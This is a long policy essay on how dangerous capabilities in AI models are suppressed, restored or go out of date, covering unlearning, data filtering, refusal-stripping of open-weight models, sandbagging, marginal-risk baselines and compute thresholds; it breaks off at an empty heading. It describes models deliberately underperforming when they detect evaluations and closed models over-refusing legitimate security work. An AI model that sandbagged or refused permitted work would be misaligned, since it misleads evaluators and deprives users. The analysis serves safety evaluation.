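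Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but often only hides it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how researchers defeated leading unlearning methods by training models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the models the dangerous material, so the models must still have contained it.

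A model that was never trained on the relevant text has no suppressed knowledge to uncover, so someone would have to teach it the subject. It may still be able to use a dangerous document well if a user supplies one, much as a mechanic can follow the manual for an engine he has never seen.

Developers can compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits (quantisation) or by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Either method can weaken an ability in the compressed copy without targeting it, but anyone who has the original model still has the full ability. Tse and colleagues list both methods among the changes that typically defeat safeguards on open-weight models, so a compressed model might lose its refusals but keep the dangerous skill.

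In the fifth case, called sandbagging, a model performs worse because it detects that it is being tested. Nobody has to restore the suppressed capability, since the model may use it as soon as the test is over.

| Cause of the low score | State of the ability | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Intact | The score jumps in a version trained not to refuse |
| Unlearning | Usually hidden | The ability returns after brief training, even on unrelated text |
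| Missing data | Knowledge absent, but the model can use supplied documents | The ability returns only with long training on the missing subject |
| Compression | Weakened in this copy, intact in the original | The original scores much higher on the same test |
| Sandbagging | Intact | The model does better on similar work that does not look like a test |

Evaluators do not always separate refusal from ignorance. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four tests of biological knowledge for Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026. On three of them, the developer marked any answer that did not match the correct one as wrong, so a refusal counted as ignorance. OpenAI, in contrast, counted Astra's refusals as correct answers.

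Refusals can even prevent evaluators from measuring a capability. The non-profit SaferAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on cyber and biological tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. SaferAI therefore learned very little about what Opus 4.7 can do, although the refusals are good evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it.

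### Putting a price on recovery

One way to compare these cases is to ask how much of the work an attacker is spared by starting from the suppressed model:

R = cost of restoring the ability / cost of building it afresh

Both costs should be for reaching the same level of performance on the same task, and should include data, staff and failed attempts as well as computing. When R is close to zero, the suppressed model gives an attacker almost everything he needs. When R is close to one, starting from that model saves him almost nothing, so for practical purposes the ability is gone.

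The ratio should be read alongside the attacker's budget. Suppose building a model with the hacking skill of Heron, the invented model from earlier, would cost $50 million, and Heron's developer has trained the skill out. If restoring it costs $2,000, R is 0.00004 and a small criminal gang can afford the repair. If a better safeguard raises the price to $5 million, R is still only 0.1, but the gang can no longer afford it. A group with $10 million can afford the repair but could not have afforded to build Heron. Suppressed models matter most to attackers like this group, whose budgets lie between the cost of restoring the skill and the cost of building the model.

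A repaired model can also be copied, so people can use it without having paid for the repair. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) quotes the creator of a free tool for removing refusals, who says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. If one repair cost $100,000 and 3,700 people used the result, the repair would cost about $27 per person. For a model that anyone can download, evaluators should therefore compare the restoration cost with the budget of the richest person willing to share the result, even if the threat model is about novices.

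The scarcity of the necessary expertise also gives some protection, but perhaps not for long. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents capable of machine-learning engineering will gradually make expertise less of a barrier, leaving the cost of the work as the main obstacle.

Successfully restoring a suppressed or damaged capability proves that restoration needs no more resources than that attempt used. A failed attempt does not establish a minimum, because it shows only that one method did not work with the resources used, and someone else may find a method that needs fewer.

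### How long unlearning and filtering last

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of retraining it withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and its parameters change slightly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attacks and found that several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone existing safeguards. The team tried removing the dangerous knowledge before a model could learn it.

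The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dual-use biology. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required.

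O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models were still resistant to this retraining after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but it restored nothing in the filtered models. The circuit-broken models must therefore still have contained the dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models had apparently never acquired it.

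The attack failed using about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so R for these models is probably above 1/1,800, but nobody knows how far above. The tested resistance is less impressive in dollars. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. At the same rate, the 500 steps that might defeat an older safeguard would cost about $5. Larger models cost more to retrain, but a well-funded attacker could spend thousands of times as much.

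O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models answered dangerous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it himself, which limits what the model adds. This is less reassuring when the attacker's plan draws on fifty papers than when he needs a single fact.

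The models were also small and far behind the frontier, and the tests measured knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. Otherwise, a model that knew no relevant biology might have seemed to know quite a lot.

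### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a much stronger adversary could do with it. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert team with good training software, its own specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That budget was more than the team would need to restore a suppressed capability, but too small to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

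Further training easily reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it to use a web browser for biology and to solve hacking challenges.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, on only one of OpenAI's four tests, and by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly.

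Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges at least once. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

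The assessment also included a discouraging result about data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but found no substantial difference in biology between it and o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more data, so their results are compatible with this one. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in the remaining half or elsewhere in the training text.

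Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their specialist training sets were small, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The result therefore shows only that this team could not turn gpt-oss into a High model with these methods.

### Models released in 2026

More recent evidence suggests that refusals remain cheap to remove while the abilities behind them have grown. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. Guerra gave no prices and named no models, so the finding suggests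 that R is very low for refusals but doesn't provide a figure. Guerra also stressed that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200 in computing costs. The Irish Times reports that by May 2026 the Financial Times could remove the refusals from a newer Meta model, Llama 3.3, in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

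The largest models may be harder to alter. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about terrorist misuse of AI, warns that the quick method may not work on frontier-scale models and can degrade them. An attacker might then have to accept a worse model or pay for slower, more careful retraining, like the kind that left gpt-oss's abilities intact.

GLM-5.2 did not need altering, since it refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The Next Web reports that it was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology. Reflection trained its model, Beam, to refuse harmful requests, and reports that it refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of them. But Reflection filtered the training data mainly for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and says filters tailored to individual harms will come in future training. Beam's protection against biological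 misuse therefore depends largely on refusal training, the kind of safeguard that others have found easiest to remove.

Few developers have tested for this as OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they had proposed to account for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

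### Why release changes the answer

Refusals are a stronger safeguard on a hosted model than on a released one, because the developer of a hosted model controls the weights and can screen requests, watch for misuse and fix safeguards that fail. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported their accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

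This protection is incomplete. Some companies let customers retrain hosted models, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a case in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The developer can close a gap like that for everyone at once. But if someone steals the weights, the developer can lose control altogether, and the model is then as hard to recall as if the developer had published it.

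Someone who downloads a model can work on it in private indefinitely. Restoring a suppressed ability can also become easier after release, because a better method developed next year will work on copies downloaded this year. A developer who relies on suppression therefore has to estimate how easy restoration will become while the model is still worth repairing.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross a misuse threshold at a lower level of released capability than a hosted one. They recommend assessing what a well-resourced actor could extract through retraining, since that actor could then publish the altered model for others to use. They reached this view even though their group includes an open-weight developer, which has an interest in lenient rules.

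OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. Evaluators are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses and, if the company plans to release the weights, to retrain it as an attacker might. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also require a new assessment. Heron could therefore be below a threshold while its developer hosts it and above the same threshold once its weights are released, even though the model itself has not changed.

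A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Before publishing them, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model if the partners had found a suppressed ability that was easy to restore.

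OpenAI's framework is less strict about compression. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils or quantises from it ordinarily need no further safeguards, which is reasonable because compression rarely adds ability. But a compressed version of a High model may have lost the dangerous skill or kept nearly all of it. CTC Sentinel notes that distillation preserves much of a large model's performance on modest hardware. The developer would therefore have to test the smaller model, including how easily someone could train the lost skill back into it.

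### When a model may be holding back

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the evaluator may not know that anything is hidden. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's framework defines sandbagging as an ability and tendency to perform so differently in evaluations than under real conditions that it undermines the evaluation. Under the framework, OpenAI can respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by using "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results".

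The framework gives no method for calculating this bound. For refusals the calculation is easy, because an evaluator can see them and count them as correct, as OpenAI did with Astra. But a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. If s is the share of questions a model answers correctly and q is the share of its wrong answers that are deliberate, its true score is

s + q(1 − s)

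If q can take any value up to 1, the upper bound is always 100 per cent, so every model that might be sandbagging crosses every threshold.

An evaluator can avoid this by asking how much sandbagging it would take to matter. If the warning level is w, the model's true score reaches it when

q = (w − s) / (1 − s)

With a warning level of 80 per cent, a model that scores 75 per cent would reach it if a fifth of its wrong answers were deliberate. For a model that scores 30 per cent, the share would have to be about 71 per cent. The second model would need much more hidden ability to be dangerous, and an evaluator has a better chance of finding that much by other means.

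One such means is to retrain the model on a few correct examples. If its score rises from 30 to 80 per cent, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples could not have taught it. Evaluators could also compare the model with others of similar size, or watch how it handles related work that does not look like a test. None of these checks is conclusive, because a model that can recognise a test and deliberately fail it might also recognise some of the checks and adjust its score to whatever seemed safe. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research category, which means it is still developing its tests and responses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing another version of the framework, so the rule may soon change.

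### Would every model count?

The same difficulty affects all worst-case testing. With enough data and computing power, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything. An evaluator who assumes an attacker has unlimited resources will therefore conclude that almost every model is dangerous, including ones that contribute nothing to the attack, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

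In the gpt-oss assessment, Wallace and colleagues excluded attackers who could train an equivalent model from scratch, since they would not need gpt-oss. With that limit, the model stayed below the High threshold despite a serious attempt to raise its capabilities above it. A worst-case test can therefore still find that a model falls below a threshold, provided the developer fixes the attacker's budget and skills before seeing the results.

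Choosing those limits is still a matter of judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A developer can therefore assume a weak attacker to justify releasing its own model, or argue for a strong one to keep competitors from releasing theirs.

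Excessive caution also does harm. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack. A rule that counted every restorable ability, however expensive to restore, could have kept those open-weight models from the people who needed them.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by comparing a new model only with those already available. Beam's report rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning it does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for this kind of comparison keeps changing. Wallace and colleagues, who also compared gpt-oss with its rivals, warn that a series of releases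 could reach the High or Critical level without a clear jump in any single release. If each new model scored three points higher than the last on a dangerous task, ten releases would raise the score by 30 points, although each developer could truthfully report only a small increase.

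## When does a dangerous capability go out of date?

Beam's developer rated its model "Limited" by comparing it with models already available, so the same model might have counted as a serious new danger a year earlier. A capability can seem out of date because defences have improved, better tools exist, or the test for it has stopped working, but only better defences make potential victims safer.

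### Patched, overtaken or badly measured

Suppose Heron, the invented hacking model, can use one known flaw to break into a file-sharing program that 100,000 organisations run. The program's maker publishes a fix, and 95 per cent of the organisations install it within three months. Heron hasn't changed, but its attack now fails against 95,000 organisations. The other 5,000 are as exposed as before. A gang can scan the internet for them, so the fix cuts the number of possible victims by much more than it cuts the gang's chance of finding one.

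The fix also leaves Heron's general skill intact. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Once the makers fix them all, an attacker could do little with a list of them, but the model could still search the next version of the software for new ones. Evaluators should therefore record whether a model used a flaw they gave it or found one by itself. Evidence from a supplied flaw may be obsolete within months, but evidence that a model can find new flaws stays relevant as long as software has flaws it can find.

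Some defences work against a whole class of attacks. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that US government agencies and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. An organisation that completes the move is no longer vulnerable to attacks that work only on the older encryption, except for data that someone has already copied.

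Biological defences usually take much longer because vaccines, unlike software patches, cannot be distributed by download. OpenAI allows for this when it decides which types of risk to track. It requires the severe harm to be either immediate or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists, so a good enough remedy could in principle remove a slow-acting threat from the framework.

Suppose nobody fixes the file-sharing program, but another company releases a model that exploits the flaw in half the time. The gang switches models and robs at least as many organisations as before. Heron no longer adds to the danger, but the program's users are no safer, and the gang can go back to Heron if it loses the newer model. Users do sometimes lose access to better models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how US export controls forced Anthropic to remove public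 access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, before the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June.

A test can also go out of date while the danger keeps growing. Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a broad knowledge exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores. Models kept improving after the scores levelled off. If a framework set a warning level of 95 per cent on a dangerous-capability test with as many faulty questions, a model could hardly reach it without cheating.

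### Fixed baselines

Whether better tools make a capability out of date depends on the baseline, which is the set of tools and knowledge an evaluator compares a model with to measure its added danger. A fixed baseline includes only what was available on a chosen date, while a moving baseline includes whatever is available when the evaluator runs the test.

OpenAI's baseline for biology and chemistry is 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For its lower threshold on AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their own output in 2024. OpenAI also uses 2021 in its definition of "net new", another condition that a type of risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. A risk is net new if nobody could cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. The definition takes account of scale, cost and the type of attacker, so an attack that a government could already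 carry out may be net new if a model enables a small gang to do it.

The phrase "without access to frontier AI" excludes competitors' models from this comparison. If another company releases a model that helps novices make weapons, the risk still counts as net new, and OpenAI has to keep tracking it.

Anthropic suggests a later date for its new-weapons threshold, where a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for known weapons has no date, so an evaluator might compare a model with today's internet, including the AI models on it.

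OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both kinds of baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, its middle tier keeps the 2021 date. The lowest tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", without giving a date for either. As search engines add better AI answers, a model could become more helpful every year and still have only a minimal advantage over them.

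### One model against three baselines

Plover is a hypothetical biology model. Researchers give large groups of novices a harmless task that simulates making a weapon and count how many finish. The last column shows Plover's advantage over each alternative.

| What the novices can use | Successes per 1,000 novices | Extra successes with Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2 | 18 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 4 | 16 |
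| Today's best rival model | 19 | 1 |
| Plover | 20 | – |

Success is ten times as likely with Plover as with the tools of 2021, but only about 5 per cent more likely than with the rival. The first comparison measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world since 2021. The second estimates what Plover's developer could prevent if it alone withheld the model.

If Plover is already on sale, the rival's developer can make the same comparison and find that its own model adds nothing. Withdrawing Plover alone would prevent one success per 1,000 novices, and withdrawing the rival alone would prevent none. If both developers withdrew their models and novices went back to 2023 models, there would be 16 fewer successes per 1,000. The marginal risks of the two models therefore add up to far less than the risk they create together.

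A moving baseline can also hide the kind of gradual climb that OpenAI's researchers warned about when they assessed gpt-oss. Suppose every developer treats an increase as negligible if it is no more than a tenth of the success rate with the best existing model. After n releases that each use the full allowance, an initial success rate r has become

r × 1.1^n

If each new model raises novices' success rate by 10% over the previous one, and leading companies together release two a month, the rate grows almost tenfold in a year (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). Novices would go from 2 successes per 1,000 to nearly 20, although every developer could truthfully report a negligible increase from each model.

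The first company to reach a dangerous level has to count nearly all of the increase, while one that matches it a month later counts almost none. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards would therefore have a reason to let a less careful competitor release first.

A fixed baseline avoids these problems but becomes harder to use as it ages. Researchers can block AI-written answers during a trial, but they cannot find many novices who have never learned anything from an AI model. Eventually, even mediocre models will be far more useful than the tools available in 2021. A threshold tied to that year would then cover nearly every model, including those much weaker than models anyone can download.

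### The case for marginal risk

Suppose the rival in the table is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If Plover's developer blocks every question about viruses, an attacker can download the rival instead, and the success rate falls only from 20 per 1,000 to 19. The block protects almost nobody, and vaccine researchers lose the better model or have to prove who they are before using it.

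Anthropic makes a similar argument about whole companies. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

The argument depends on what an attacker can get from the rival model. If the rival were a hosted model whose safeguards left attackers no better off than with the models of 2023, an unprotected Plover would add 16 successes per 1,000 instead of one. The developer of a hosted rival might also tighten its safeguards or withdraw it next month. An open-weight rival is a much better reason to relax safeguards because copies of it will remain available.

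### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

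The clause concerns safeguards and does not change the thresholds, so a model that was High would still be High. Fortune (2025) reported when the clause appeared that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does not explicitly allow this, but it could have that effect by lowering the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a rival that "releases a high-risk system", but the framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. A private model is of little use to outside attackers unless somebody steals it, so it is a poor reason to relax protections against misuse.

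Staying more protective than a careless competitor may not require much. If the competitor blocked a tenth of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that condition by blocking a fifth. The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, and how much it provides depends on the baseline used to measure added risk. OpenAI's change might add very little risk compared with the day after the competitor's release, although the two companies' decisions together would have added a great deal compared with the day before it.

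Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models that exceed the thresholds. The framework does not repeat the clause's conditions for this step, so a comparison with rivals could influence the decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

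Anthropic has fewer restrictions on its actions but stricter disclosure rules. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. When the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

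If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

If Anthropic had built Plover, it would have to tell readers both that the model is dangerous in absolute terms and that it adds only one success per 1,000. A government deciding whether the industry needs new rules could learn far more from the first statement, because no single company can fix the overall risk. The weakness of this approach is that a high absolute risk has no automatic consequence, so Anthropic could report a grave danger and still go ahead with the required approvals.

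### Using the lag behind the frontier

Open-weight models provide the strongest support for the marginal-risk argument, but they also keep old dangerous capabilities available, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. A model that could write a working attack when it was downloaded in 2024 will still be able to write the same attack in 2030. Whether the attack still works will depend on whether its targets' defenses have improved.

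*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that in 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. Its conclusion was about the models available then, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. Estimates of the gap often compare the United States with China, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese companies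 could not follow closely behind US ones, for example by learning from the outputs of US models or adopting efficiency improvements that US companies have already proved. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in cybersecurity and biology fits the shorter estimate. However, the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability.

During the lag, a dangerous skill exists only in models whose developers can still restrict them. The time available to prepare defences is roughly

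h + L

where h is how long the developer holds the model back and L is the time between its release and the arrival of an equally skilled open-weight model. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. If L is six and a half months, defenders would have had about ten and a half months in all.

This assumes that competitors start catching up only when they can see the released model. If they work independently, they make progress while the developer holds the model back, so L shrinks and defenders gain less from the delay. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that release does matter, because if following US companies gives Chinese ones about six months of progress, a further six-month delay in US releases would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from.

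Some recent measures could help defenders use this time. Lau and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. In August, OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical capabilities nearly four weeks before the release, saying it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists.

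Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that models able to find software flaws at scale can also help to secure critical systems. Suppose an open-weight model due in seven months will be able to find 200 exploitable flaws in a widely used program. If a closed model finds 190 of them now and the program's maker fixes 180, users who install the updates will still be exposed to 20 flaws when the open-weight model arrives, while those who never update will be exposed to all 200. One flaw may be enough for an attacker, so the updated program will be harder to attack but still vulnerable.

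Six months may be enough to patch a browser, but it is much too short to build a vaccine factory or improve the ventilation in a country's hospitals. A six-month delay before a capability becomes freely available could therefore make a cyber capability much less dangerous but do little to reduce the danger of a biological one.

The value of this time also limits the marginal-risk argument. Safeguards on a closed model can be worth having even if an unrestricted equivalent will appear in seven months, because attackers do not have it yet. A developer who includes expected future releases in the baseline would give up those months of protection.

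### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds can become outdated while the danger grows. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that lawmakers use them because training compute generally corresponds to a model's performance, with occasional surprising leaps, so a law can use compute to target a level of performance and the risk that goes with it. Besides the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives another early example, the threshold of 10^26 in an executive order by President Biden. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also uses 10^26.

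The connection between compute and performance changes as training methods improve. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by g each year, and the ability now takes C operations, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table applies 3, 60 and a value in between to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

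| Yearly improvement (g) | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 12 months | 10^24 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

If the compute limit stays fixed, models just below it become more capable every year, so more of the models the law was meant to cover fall outside it. Even at the slowest of these rates, in two years a model would need only about a ninth of the compute to match today's 10^26-operation models.

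An early sign of the problem came in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less compute in its first stage of training than its predecessor.

Kaplan gave stronger evidence in December 2026, saying that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about what it means for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. California's threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models while missing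 others that were at the frontier when they came out.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

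Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

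Developers can also improve a model in ways that barely count towards a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none covers inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. An attacker who runs a model 300 times instead of once may get much more out of it without adding any training compute. *Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on staying under a threshold by further training a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding one of them. Further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the first stage of training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

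Pretraining loss also becomes outdated as a measure of capability, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on this measure. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine several checks instead, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company.

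### Who can change the number

The laws differ in how easily someone can lower an outdated threshold.

| Law or bill | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission issues a delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature amends the law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | 10^26 | The energy secretary proposes a new definition and Congress approves it |

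A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes using powers the original law gave it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Commission can use one to change the compute threshold or add new benchmarks without full parliamentary approval. This makes the law easier to update, but officials still have to work out what the new threshold should be.

California's law is less flexible. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed that power to address opposition to the bill, and excluded models below the compute threshold. The Senate bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only if both houses passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before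 Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

If a legislature took a year to enact a threshold that is correct today, the threshold would be three times too high by then at the slowest estimated rate of progress, and 60 times too high at the fastest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

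*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that capability tests are unsuitable as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced model might pose. A law could instead use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and use the results to decide which safeguards they need. The MAIAM paper similarly treats compute as a floor that can bring a model under stricter rules but cannot show that the model is safe.

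Companies can assess models that fall below legal compute thresholds. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, unlike its governance framework, does not depend on those thresholds. But a developer with no such policy could train a capable model below the threshold and have no legal duty to test it.

Even frequent updates may not keep compute thresholds useful indefinitely. *The Closing Window* points out that falling compute requirements would eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one, governments could lower the threshold again but would have little hope of enforcing it.

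## How have weapons rules treated chemical weapons that have decayed?

A compute threshold replaces a judgment about danger with an easily measured number, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses dates in a similar way. The treaty, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. But farmers and builders still dig up gas shells from the two world wars, many too rusty to fire, and negotiators had to decide what a government must do when it finds one.

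### Age first, then condition

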